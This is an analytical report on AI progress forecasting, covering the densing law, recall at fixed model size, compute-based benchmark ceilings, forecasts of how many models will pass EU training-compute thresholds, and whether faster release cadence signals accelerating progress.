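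Algorithmic progress also shows up in parameter counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) gives the most quoted example. The smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU was Google's PaLM in 2022, with 540 billion parameters, and Phi-3-mini in 2024, with 3.8 billion. That is a 142-fold reduction. Since 142 is 2 to the power 7.15, the size halved about seven times in two years:

24 months / 7.15 = 3.4 months per halving

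However, PaLM is the wrong starting point. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022 with 70 billion parameters, an eighth of PaLM's size. Measured from Chinchilla, the parameter count fell 18-fold in 25 months, halving about every six months.

Training compute fell more slowly than size. Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Phi-3-mini, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22, an eighth as much. The rest of the reduction in size came from training a small model on nearly 900 tokens per parameter instead of 20. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) credits the result entirely to the training data, a mixture of heavily filtered web text and synthetic text. The 7.5 × 10^22 figure excludes any compute that other models used to write the synthetic text.

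### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, turned comparisons like this into a measurement. They define a model's capability density as the size that a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the model's actual size:

density = f⁻¹(score) / actual parameters

Here f gives the reference model's score at a given size, and f⁻¹ gives the size for a given score. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

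The reference models are much too small to trace this curve directly, so Xiao and colleagues estimated it in two steps:

1. They trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. From these they fitted a formula for the loss on the benchmarks' answers, with parameters and training tokens as inputs.
2. Such small models mostly guess on the benchmarks themselves. The researchers therefore took larger, fully trained models from the MiniCPM-3 series and fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score.

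A large model with little training can reach the same loss as a small model with a lot, so the paper fixed the reference model's training at 1 trillion tokens. As a check, it fitted the second curve to models below 4 billion parameters, and the curve predicted the scores of two much larger models well.

They then calculated the density of 29 open base models released since Meta's first Llama in February 2023. The scores came from MMLU, a set of reasoning puzzles called BBH, the mathematics test MATH, and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Llama's density was below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. A line through the record-holders gives

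ln(highest density) = A × days + B, with A ≈ 0.007

The doubling time is ln(2)/A, or about 99 days, the usually quoted 3.3 months. The body of the paper gives A = 0.0073 and a doubling time of 95 days. On MMLU alone, the rate was about 50% higher after ChatGPT's release than before it.

According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the November 2025 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for capability per parameter. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about 11-fold a year. Prices have fallen even faster. Scientific American reports that the price of using a model that scores just above 60% on MMLU fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens in about two years, but better serving software accounts for part of that.

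The law describes the densest model at each date, not the typical one. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models of 2024 but far from the densest. The team behind the law also develops the MiniCPM models, which hold some of the density records, and it trained its reference models on MiniCPM's training text. That choice affects every density estimate, but probably affects the growth rate less.

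Density also rises when a developer trains a model for longer, because the reference model always gets 1 trillion tokens. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3, has roughly the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, so its density would be about 2.9. If it were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as many as the first Llama, its density would be about 1.2. Longer training alone therefore multiplies density by about 2.4, while the measured rise was at least 30-fold. Better data and methods presumably explain much of the remainder, along with any benchmark questions that leaked into the training text.

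Extending the trend to very small models gives implausible results. If the parameter count needed to pass 60% on MMLU had halved every 3.5 months after Phi-3-mini's release in April 2024, a model with 160 million parameters could have passed by August 2025. Gemma 3 270M, which Google released that month, is almost 70% larger, but Li reports that models like it score close to random on the standard benchmarks. Google may not have tried to maximise its MMLU score, so this is only one weak test. Still, a forecaster shouldn't use the halving time to predict how small a capable model can get.

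### Factual recall at a fixed size

If every ability became denser at the same rate, newer models would know more facts than older ones of the same size. Li checked this with the recall test that he also uses to estimate the sizes of closed models. He took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

β₁ is 0.149, close to the slope in his size estimates. With a density doubling every 3.5 months, β₂ would have to be

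0.149 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5 = 0.0128

or 15 points a year at constant size. The fitted value was 0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033, which includes zero.

The first version of the paper, with 96 models, also found no significant change. The two readers who found the flaws in its size estimates re-ran this regression too. They controlled for each developer and model family, left out the open models that Li used to sort the questions by difficulty, and tried both scoring rules. In every variant, the change was at most 0.4 points a month in either direction.

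The data are still consistent with slow progress. The model size needed for a given level of recall would halve about every 14 months at the top of the interval, and in nearly three years at the central estimate.

Li then ran the same kind of regression on developers' published scores on four other tests. SimpleQA asks short factual questions, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions that require reasoning.

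| Test | Open models | Share of variation explained by size alone | Gain per year at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's recall test | 93 | 91% | 1 point |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.4 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 7 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 10 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 24 points |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the less a model's size explains its score, and the faster scores rise at a fixed size. Li's explanation is that better training can teach a skill such as algebra with fewer parameters, but an arbitrary date takes up about the same space in any model. Li's comparison includes no programming tests, but they make up two of the five tests behind the densing law.

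The 91% figure somewhat overstates how well parameter count predicts capability. Li dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, so the remaining questions tend to separate large models from small ones. SimpleQA doesn't have that filter and gives a similar result, but with only ten models.

Li's result shows that the densing law doesn't apply to all abilities. He presents it as a falsification of the law, which is too strong, because Xiao and colleagues never tested recall of obscure facts. Until mid-2025, developers of open models roughly tripled the number of training tokens per active parameter each year, yet recall at a given size hardly changed. This fits the idea that storage space, not exposure to text, limits how many rare facts a model knows.

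### Distillation, leaked questions and the choice of test

Xiao and colleagues found little evidence that distillation, in its usual form, explains why small models improved so much. They compared larger models with the smaller ones that developers had made from them by distillation or pruning (removing parts of a model). Llama 3.2's 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B were all less dense (less capable for their size) than the models they came from. Only Gemma 2 9B was denser. The researchers suspect that the smaller models didn't get enough training after compression.

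Small models can also learn from large ones indirectly, through synthetic text. Developers don't always document this, but shared mistakes on Li's test can hint at it. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as each of GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and models from Mistral and Alibaba in 36–50% of the cases where both models were wrong. Li thinks Baidu trained ERNIE heavily on the output of several models. If this practice is common, whether good models keep getting smaller depends partly on whether developers keep training large ones.

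Leaked benchmark questions would make a model look denser than it is. Xiao and colleagues left out assistants because fine-tuning data can resemble the tests, but many developers now mix such data into pre-training as well, a problem the team acknowledges is unsolved. Zhang, Jin and colleagues checked for leakage more directly in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They tested whether models released after the AIME 2025 mathematics contest did better on its problems than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would predict. Across 90 models, they found a small positive shift that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). The comparison can't detect leakage of MATH-500 itself, since all 90 models came out after that test.

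A developer can also train for a type of problem without seeing the test questions. Kaliaperumal gives the example of Claude Opus 5, which nearly quadrupled the record on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 but only tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on Witness, an independent set of puzzles.

Density is only meaningful on tests where models still have plenty of room to improve. OpenAI's o1 reached 91.8% on MMLU in late 2024, slightly above the estimated level of human experts. The reference curve is almost flat near that score, so a one-point gain can correspond to a very large increase in equivalent size.

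### Training compute as a predictor

Zhang and colleagues used training compute instead of size. They collected scores for about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and tested roughly 2,400 more themselves. Most are post-trained versions, and many share a base model. Models with the same training compute can score very differently, so the researchers didn't fit an average. They estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute fail to beat:

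best attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀(compute))

σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so the curve starts at a floor of y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. With 10^24 FLOP, the best attainable scores are 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 70% on BBH, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on the hardest MATH problems, 54% on MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and 42% on GPQA.

To test whether the curves held over time, they divided the leaderboard into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three and applied it to the period that followed. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more of the later models scored above the curve than intended. The results were similar for the models that the team tested itself, which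 were released up to March 2026. Mathematics was again the main exception, and the gains were mostly among models trained with a lot of compute.

This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because even a flat line that ignores compute misses the 98% target by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve. On a stricter measure that also counts how far each score lies from the line, the curve's error is about a fifth lower than the flat line's. The later periods are only three months long, so the test provides little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

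Under the densing law, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every few months. This seems to conflict with the stable curves, in which the best score for a given amount of compute hardly changes. Longer training resolves part of the conflict, because it adds compute without adding parameters. The choice of tests probably matters too. Three of the five tests behind the densing law are on mathematics or programming. Zhang and colleagues had no programming test, and the curve that moved was the one for mathematics.

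Their stable result for GPQA also differs from that of Li, who found rapid improvement on the hardest part of the test. The leaderboard scores the four stable tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, so the model can't work through the problem first. On mathematics and IFEval, the model writes out a response. Developers, by contrast, usually report GPQA scores with reasoning switched on. The time trend in Li's table may therefore come largely from models learning to reason in writing.

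Base models score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but well below it on mathematics and IFEval, where post-training adds much more. Zhang and colleagues count only pre-training compute, so progress in post-training looks like a change over time.

### Size, compute and date compared

No study here includes size, compute and date in the same regression. Li uses size and date, while Zhang and colleagues use compute in successive periods in one analysis and size and date in another. A combined study would need reliable compute figures for many models. Some published figures are unsuitable because their compilers inferred them from benchmark scores.

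Two analyses by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between predicting scores from model size and date and predicting them from training compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Training a model of this size takes 10^24 FLOP if it sees about 13 trillion tokens, a realistic number for a recent model. At that budget, the compute curve fitted to all periods together gives 56% on MMLU-Pro, close to the 52% from size and date, so compute accounts for most of what the date seemed to add. On the MATH problems the same method gives 54%, far below 94%, so the date still matters a great deal when compute is known.

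Model size still mattered as small models improved. On both tests, increasing size raised the best attainable score by more in the later part of the data than in the earlier part. Small models have nearly reached the ceiling in mathematics, but larger models still score clearly higher on MMLU-Pro.

All three predictors leave out how much computation a model uses to answer. Kaliaperumal gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 100 grade-school mathematics problems. It solved 58 with one answer each and 62 by majority vote among four attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least one of the four attempts was right on 79 problems, so a perfect way of choosing among them would have raised the score from 58 to 79 with the same parameters. Xiao and colleagues suggest redefining density in terms of the computation used to answer, for much the same reason.

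### What a forecaster can infer from a model's size

Size alone predicts fairly well how many obscure facts a model knows. On Li's line, a model with 100 billion parameters should answer about 56% of his questions, give or take 8 points, whether it came out in 2023 or 2026. A model that often refuses to answer will score lower. Size alone is almost useless for predicting mathematics scores, since a model with 13 billion parameters could have a best score of 3% or 94%.

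A model's size and release date give a reasonable idea of the best score any model of that size could get, but not of the score a particular model will get. Qwen3.5 Flash, with 35 billion parameters, matched the overall capability score of GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion and came out two months earlier. Under the densing law, the parameters needed for a given capability fall only 1.5-fold in two months. A forecaster who applied the law to GLM-4.7 would therefore have expected an equally capable model to have about 240 billion parameters, seven times as many as Qwen3.5 Flash has. The law could still be correct for the densest models.

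In a mixture-of-experts model, recall follows the total parameter count more closely than the active count. Trinity Large has 400 billion total parameters, so it should score about 66% on Li's test, whereas a prediction from its 13 billion active parameters would be only 42%. For reasoning and other skills, the better starting point is training compute, which depends on the active count. Training Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and at that level the curve from Zhang and colleagues gives a best attainable MMLU-Pro score slightly above 56%. That may be too low, because mixture-of-experts models get more from each unit of compute than dense ones, and many of the models used to fit the curve are dense.

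Forecasters also need to refit such curves as training methods change, but they don't need to test every new model. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the resources needed for full testing, by choosing models that cover the whole range of compute.

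## Forecasts of how many large models will be released

Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, which makes it convenient for regulators. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, the developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. How much work this creates depends on how many models pass the threshold. Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate that number. One divides up a compute budget, while the other projects a number of models and then assigns each one a size.

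### Dividing up a compute budget

Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025. They use historical data up to 2023 and predict each year from 2024 to 2028 in five steps:

1. Project the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year.
2. Assign a share of it to training models that developers will release.
3. Fix the share of that training compute that goes to the year's largest run.
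4. Spread the rest over size classes, using a log-linear rule that was stable in past years.
5. Draw models at random in each class until its compute runs out, and count those above the threshold.

For 2023, the training compute to divide up is 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, and 90% of it goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. A log-linear rule that gives 90% to the top class gives 9% to the next and 0.9% to the one below that:

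| Size compared with the largest run | Share of compute | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth to the full size | 90% | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| A hundredth to a tenth | 9% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| A thousandth to a hundredth | 0.9% | 1.2 × 10^24 |

Each class has a tenth of the compute of the class above, but its models also use a tenth as much each, so every class has roughly the same number of models. That number depends on the size of the largest run. The largest 2023 model on Epoch AI's list is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If model sizes are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the average model in the top class takes 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the class has enough compute for about six models.

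By the same arithmetic, about four of the six should be above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's list has four from 2023: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Inflection-2. This match is only weak support, because the 2023 total presumably comes from much the same public record as Epoch's list.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81, with an interval from 45 to 148. The forecasts exclude adapted versions of released models, so a law that uses these thresholds could affect more models.

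They checked the procedure against the model counts for 2020 to 2023, but the same years informed the parameters, which weakens the test. A rule fitted to a few years will often reproduce them whether or not it holds for the next five. The share of compute that goes to released models is also hard to observe. According to media reports that Epoch AI cites, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training or serving its products.

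### Starting from the number of models

Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025 has no fixed budget. It works as follows:

1. Project the largest training run from three inputs: the cost of its hardware, the computation per dollar and the length of the run. On past trends, its compute grows 4.6-fold a year.
2. Project how many notable models appear each year.
3. Take the spread of model sizes relative to the largest run from 2010 to 2024, and reshape it so that a chosen number of models fall within a factor of ten of the largest.
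4. Draw the projected number of models from that distribution and count those above the threshold.

The median scenario extends past trends. The other two combine low or high values for three of the inputs:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
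| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch chose the scenarios partly by asking 13 of its staff for forecasts. Each scenario has an 80% interval, which covers only uncertainty in the inputs shared by all three, such as hardware prices and the length of training runs. The range from 61 to 528 is therefore a better measure of overall uncertainty than any single interval, although Epoch doesn't give it a probability.

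The investment figures don't quite fit the stated trend. Epoch starts from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and says spending grows about threefold a year. At that rate, spending would exceed $700 billion after five years, but the median scenario reaches $200 billion, which implies growth of about 2.3-fold a year. Part of the difference is deliberate, since Epoch reduced the 2030 figure from roughly $300 billion after estimating how much electricity all the training runs would need. The mismatch probably has little effect on the forecast number of models above 10^26 FLOP, which depends more on the total number of models and the distribution of their sizes. Using the size distribution from one unusual year instead of another can change the counts by up to a factor of two.

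Electricity requirements also make the top of the range look unlikely. In 2030, the median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts for training, roughly half of the 100 or so that Epoch expects AI data centres worldwide to have. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts for training, nearly all the capacity in the highest outside forecast Epoch found for AI data centres.

Epoch tested its method on years it had held back, which is a fairer check than Kumar and Manning's. With data only up to 2022, the method predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of 5 models across four compute thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. But these tests don't cover the whole procedure, because Epoch extended the trend in training compute directly instead of rebuilding it from investment and hardware prices.

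The forecasts are closer than one would expect from their methods. Epoch's median forecast is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, and Kumar and Manning's is 81 by the end of that year. Roughly interpolating Epoch's figures gives about 150 for the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval.

### Why fixed thresholds catch more models every year

Both forecasts have the number of models above a fixed threshold rising faster each year, while Kumar and Manning's median number within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year. A simplified version of their rule explains why. Suppose the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute, and the rest follows the pattern in the 2023 example. Then, with ln for the natural logarithm,

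new models above a threshold ≈ ln(largest run / threshold) / s

If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, the ratio inside the logarithm is always 10, so the number of models is 2.3 / s however large the runs become. The count is 15 a year if the largest run takes about 15% of the compute. In the 2023 example, Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 37%, so only six models fell in the top class. The forecast therefore implies that developers will spread compute over more large runs than they did in that example.

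For a fixed threshold, the ratio grows with the largest run. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year and s stays at 15%, then under the formula the number of new models above the threshold rises by ln(4.1) / 0.15, or about nine, each year. If 15 new models exceed the threshold one year, about 24 will exceed it the next year and 34 the year after. The cumulative total rises faster still, because models from earlier years remain above the threshold.

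Epoch's median scenario fits the same formula, even though Epoch didn't use it. Total training compute in that scenario is about five times that of the largest run, so s is about 20% and the formula gives 11 or 12 models near the top. Epoch assumes 11 for 2030.

Epoch AI has already found rapid growth at a lower threshold, from two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to more than 40 released in 2023 alone. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, raising a threshold tenfold only delays this growth by about 20 months.

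Whether the number of models near the top stays steady depends on the largest run keeping its share. If one company trained a model far larger than anyone else's, most other models would no longer count as near the top, even though their sizes hadn't changed.

### How Epoch AI finds models above 10^25 FLOP

Few developers of such models publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to find candidates first and then estimate their compute. It reviewed every recent release from seven developers with enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. For less well-known developers, it looked for models with benchmark scores at least as high as the lowest score among the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. It also checked Chinese leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

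If a developer gives the size and the number of training tokens, or the hardware and the training time, Epoch calculates the compute from those. For other language models, it estimates compute from benchmark scores:

1. Collect the model's scores, along with those of models whose compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve from compute to score, using only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.
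3. Read off the compute that corresponds to the model's score on each curve.
4. Take the median across benchmarks.

Epoch tested this method by hiding the known compute of models one at a time and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are on the list because Epoch estimated their compute at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from their benchmark scores. If those estimates are 2.2 times too high, both models should come off the list.

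The method also becomes less accurate over time. As training becomes more efficient, a newer model reaches the same score with less compute, so the old curves overestimate its training compute. Epoch doesn't use them for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on how long they compute before answering. Scores have also become less useful for the search, because small models can now match a score like GPT-4's, which in 2023 indicated a very large training run. The same filter would now produce a long list of false candidates.

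The result is a list of 33 models, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a count of "over 30" as of June 2025. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Eight models have no compute figure and are listed because of their performance and their developers' resources. Epoch found 22 more models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP, but it can't confidently rule them out.

Epoch's own forecast counts each base model once, but the list includes GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately. Epoch thinks the reasoning models o1 and o3 probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. The forecast would count any of the three that share a base as one model.

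### Comparing the forecasts with the record

Epoch's median scenario has 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. Its list has two, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. The actual shortfall may be smaller, because as of November 2026 the list had no models released after mid-2025, which leaves out half of the first forecast year.

One later model, Grok 4, is known. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Musk says it has the same base as Grok 3, so it may not add to a count of base models.

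Open-weight models can't fill the gap. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so its pre-training would pass 10^26 FLOP only with about 160 trillion tokens:

10^26 / (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14

K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to pass 10^26 FLOP, more than nine times the 17 trillion used for Trinity Large. It would pass 10^25 with 16 trillion, which is much more plausible. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP therefore depends almost entirely on closed developers, whose figures are missing. To reach 30 such models by the start of 2027, the seven developers in Epoch's full review and Anthropic would have needed almost four separate training runs each in two years.

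Developers have the hardware for larger training runs. The largest data centre Epoch knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, these would perform 10^26 operations in about four days and 2.4 × 10^27 in 100 days, five times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

Developers with enough hardware for one big run may use it for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend from earlier GPT models, but OpenAI used less for it than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to better post-training. It roughly estimates that a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match one that had cost about $200 million to pre-train. OpenAI could therefore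 spend less on the final run and more on experiments. Both forecasts extend trends from before this change, and Epoch says that it doesn't model such shifts. If other developers did the same, there would be fewer models above 10^26 FLOP than the median forecasts, at least for a while.

Data on chips and spending provide a partial check on the growth rates:

| Growth per year | Rate |
|---|---|
| Total compute, assumed by Kumar and Manning | 4.1-fold |
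| Computing power for the largest run, implied by Epoch's median trend | about 4.1-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5-fold |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | about 3.3-fold |
| Compute spending, Anthropic | 4-fold |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | 3-fold |

The chip figure comes from Epoch AI, which notes that growth was roughly 6-fold in 2023. The data-centre figure is converted from Epoch AI's doubling time of seven months, and the spending figures come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chip sales are growing much more slowly than Kumar and Manning assume for total compute. Growth of 4.1-fold remains plausible for the leading companies, because they are growing faster than the market and each dollar buys more computation every year, but it looks too high for everyone else. That would mean fewer mid-sized runs than forecast, with more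 of the compute going to the largest runs.

The record for 10^25 FLOP is better, at least up to mid-2025. About a dozen of the 33 models date from the first half of 2025, a pace of 24 a year. If that pace held for the rest of 2025 and the number of new models then rose by nine each year, the total would reach about 170 by the end of 2028, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 165. This supports their starting level but not their growth rate, because the yearly increase of nine comes from their own assumptions. Some indirect evidence also comes from Bertuzzi (2026), who wrote in April in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

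The prediction of 14 to 16 models a year near the top in compute does about as well. The threshold, a tenth of Grok 3's compute, is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Four models released in the first half of 2025 have estimates above that, and five others have no compute estimate. So between four and nine models passed the threshold in half a year, a rate of 8 to 18 a year. This range includes the forecast, but it is wide enough to include many other forecasts too.

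Neither forecast can be scored, because the public record is not enough to confirm or rule out that there were 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, or that there are 30 now. An earlier, simpler prediction is a little easier to judge. In 2024, Epoch AI wrote that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year and be more than 1,000 times larger than models at the 10^24 level by 2026. Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, slightly later than predicted. The largest known run is about half of the 10^27 FLOP needed for the second part of the prediction.

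Even a complete list may not be enough to score the forecast for 2030, because Epoch AI's forecast covers only notable models. In the median scenario, the first training run above 10^28 FLOP comes in 2028. A model with 10^26 FLOP would then fall below the 1% cost threshold in Epoch AI's notability criteria and have to qualify in some other way. Someone scoring the forecast in 2030 from the list of notable models would miss many of the models it predicts. They would miss even more by using Epoch AI's interactive chart, which leaves out models that have no estimate to plot.

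### What this means for the EU's threshold

If either forecast is roughly right, a rule written for a few models will soon apply to well over a hundred. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so Kumar and Manning's median for 2028 would mean between four and five models per person. The actual workload should be lighter, because developers withdraw old models and some models never reach the European market.

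The legal count could also differ from both forecasts. Epoch AI points out that the EU's guidelines treat a modified model as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. This applies only when one company modifies another's model. Fine-tuning rarely uses close to that much compute, but a company that post-trained another developer's model with half of the original compute would add a model to the legal count but not to Epoch's forecast.

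Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and updating it regularly. Kumar and Manning expect almost the same number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run. A tenth of Grok 4's compute would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the current threshold. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list that have a compute figure, only six are at or above that level.

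The objection to raising the threshold is that models with the same training compute keep getting better. Epoch cites estimates that each year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold increase in compute. At those rates, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained three years earlier with between 6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A threshold that rises with the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it exempts models that would have been at the frontier a few years before.

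The choice therefore depends on what the rule is for. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a threshold that moves with them. If the concern is a particular danger, such as help with making a weapon, the number of stronger models doesn't matter, and there is a case for lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. But compute is a poor measure of such a danger, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that its link with capability has weakened.

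The Commission can change the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 without a new law, by a delegated act under Article 51. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities. The Commission had not committed to a change as of April, and the threshold was still 10^25 in September.

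No training-compute threshold would cover every powerful model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below one: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers. None of the rules it surveys attaches any duty to the compute used for answering. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model it hasn't been notified about, but only if it learns of the model some other way.

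A threshold that moves with the frontier would also require the regulator to know the size of the largest training run. The Commission should have better figures than the public, since developers have to notify it of models above 10^25 FLOP. But it would have to trust the training compute they report, because no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify it, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Even an unverified yearly total of notified models, without names, would give forecasters a much better count to test their predictions against than they have now.

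## Whether faster releases mean faster progress

A company that trains AI models can use its current model to help build the next one. In June 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) argued that if this works even a little, the companies that benefit should release products and models more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at any other developer.

*Recursive self-improvement from AI models*, a February 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues from release intervals that AI models might soon improve five to ten times as fast. OpenAI had replaced the December version of Codex, its programming model, in under two months, when gaps of six months or a year had been common. At that rate, it would make four major updates a year, and the post expects better models to shorten the wait further, perhaps to a month by the third update. The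 post adds that progress would be slowed by the models' need for human guidance, by lawyers who may have to approve releases, by safety testing, and by limits on energy and computing power.

Going from monthly updates to faster improvement takes a further assumption, which is that each update is as large as the old ones were.

### A count of major releases

*Plotting AI model release cadence* tested Mollick's claim the day after he made it by counting five developers' major releases since early 2023. The count covers new flagship models and major new versions. It is meant to leave out point releases but includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the line between major and minor is a matter of judgement.

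It gives each developer's total and its number of releases in the last four quarters. Subtracting one from the other gives the rate in the first ten quarters:

| Developer | Total | Per year, first ten quarters | Last four quarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 2.8 | 6 | 2.1-fold |
| OpenAI | 11 | 2.4 | 5 | 2.1-fold |
| Google | 8 | 1.6 | 4 | 2.5-fold |
| Meta | 7 | 2.8 | 0 | none released |
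| DeepSeek | 5 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.7-fold |

The analysis concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI accelerated and the other three did not. It discounts Google because its rate was flat through 2025 and rose only in a burst in 2026. But by the simple comparison in the table, Google sped up slightly more than either Anthropic or OpenAI. Meta's zero is also wrong, or at least debatable, because it leaves out Muse Spark from April 2026, which Epoch AI's capability index puts slightly above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

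The numbers are small enough for chance to matter. If Anthropic's 13 releases had fallen at random over the 14 quarters, six or more would have landed in the last four quarters about 14% of the time. The equivalent figures are 18% for OpenAI and 17% for Google. Developers space their releases out, so chance probably produces such clusters less often than this. Even so, none of the three records is strong evidence of acceleration by itself.

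The contrast between the two leaders and the rest also faded soon after Mollick described it. Epoch AI lists the models it has scored up to August 2026, and they include several quick updates from the companies he thought were not speeding up:

| Series | Earlier gap | Next gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Flash, 3.5 to 3.6 to 3.7 | 63 days | 23 days |
| Meta's Muse Spark, first version to 1.1 to 1.2 | 92 days | 27 days |
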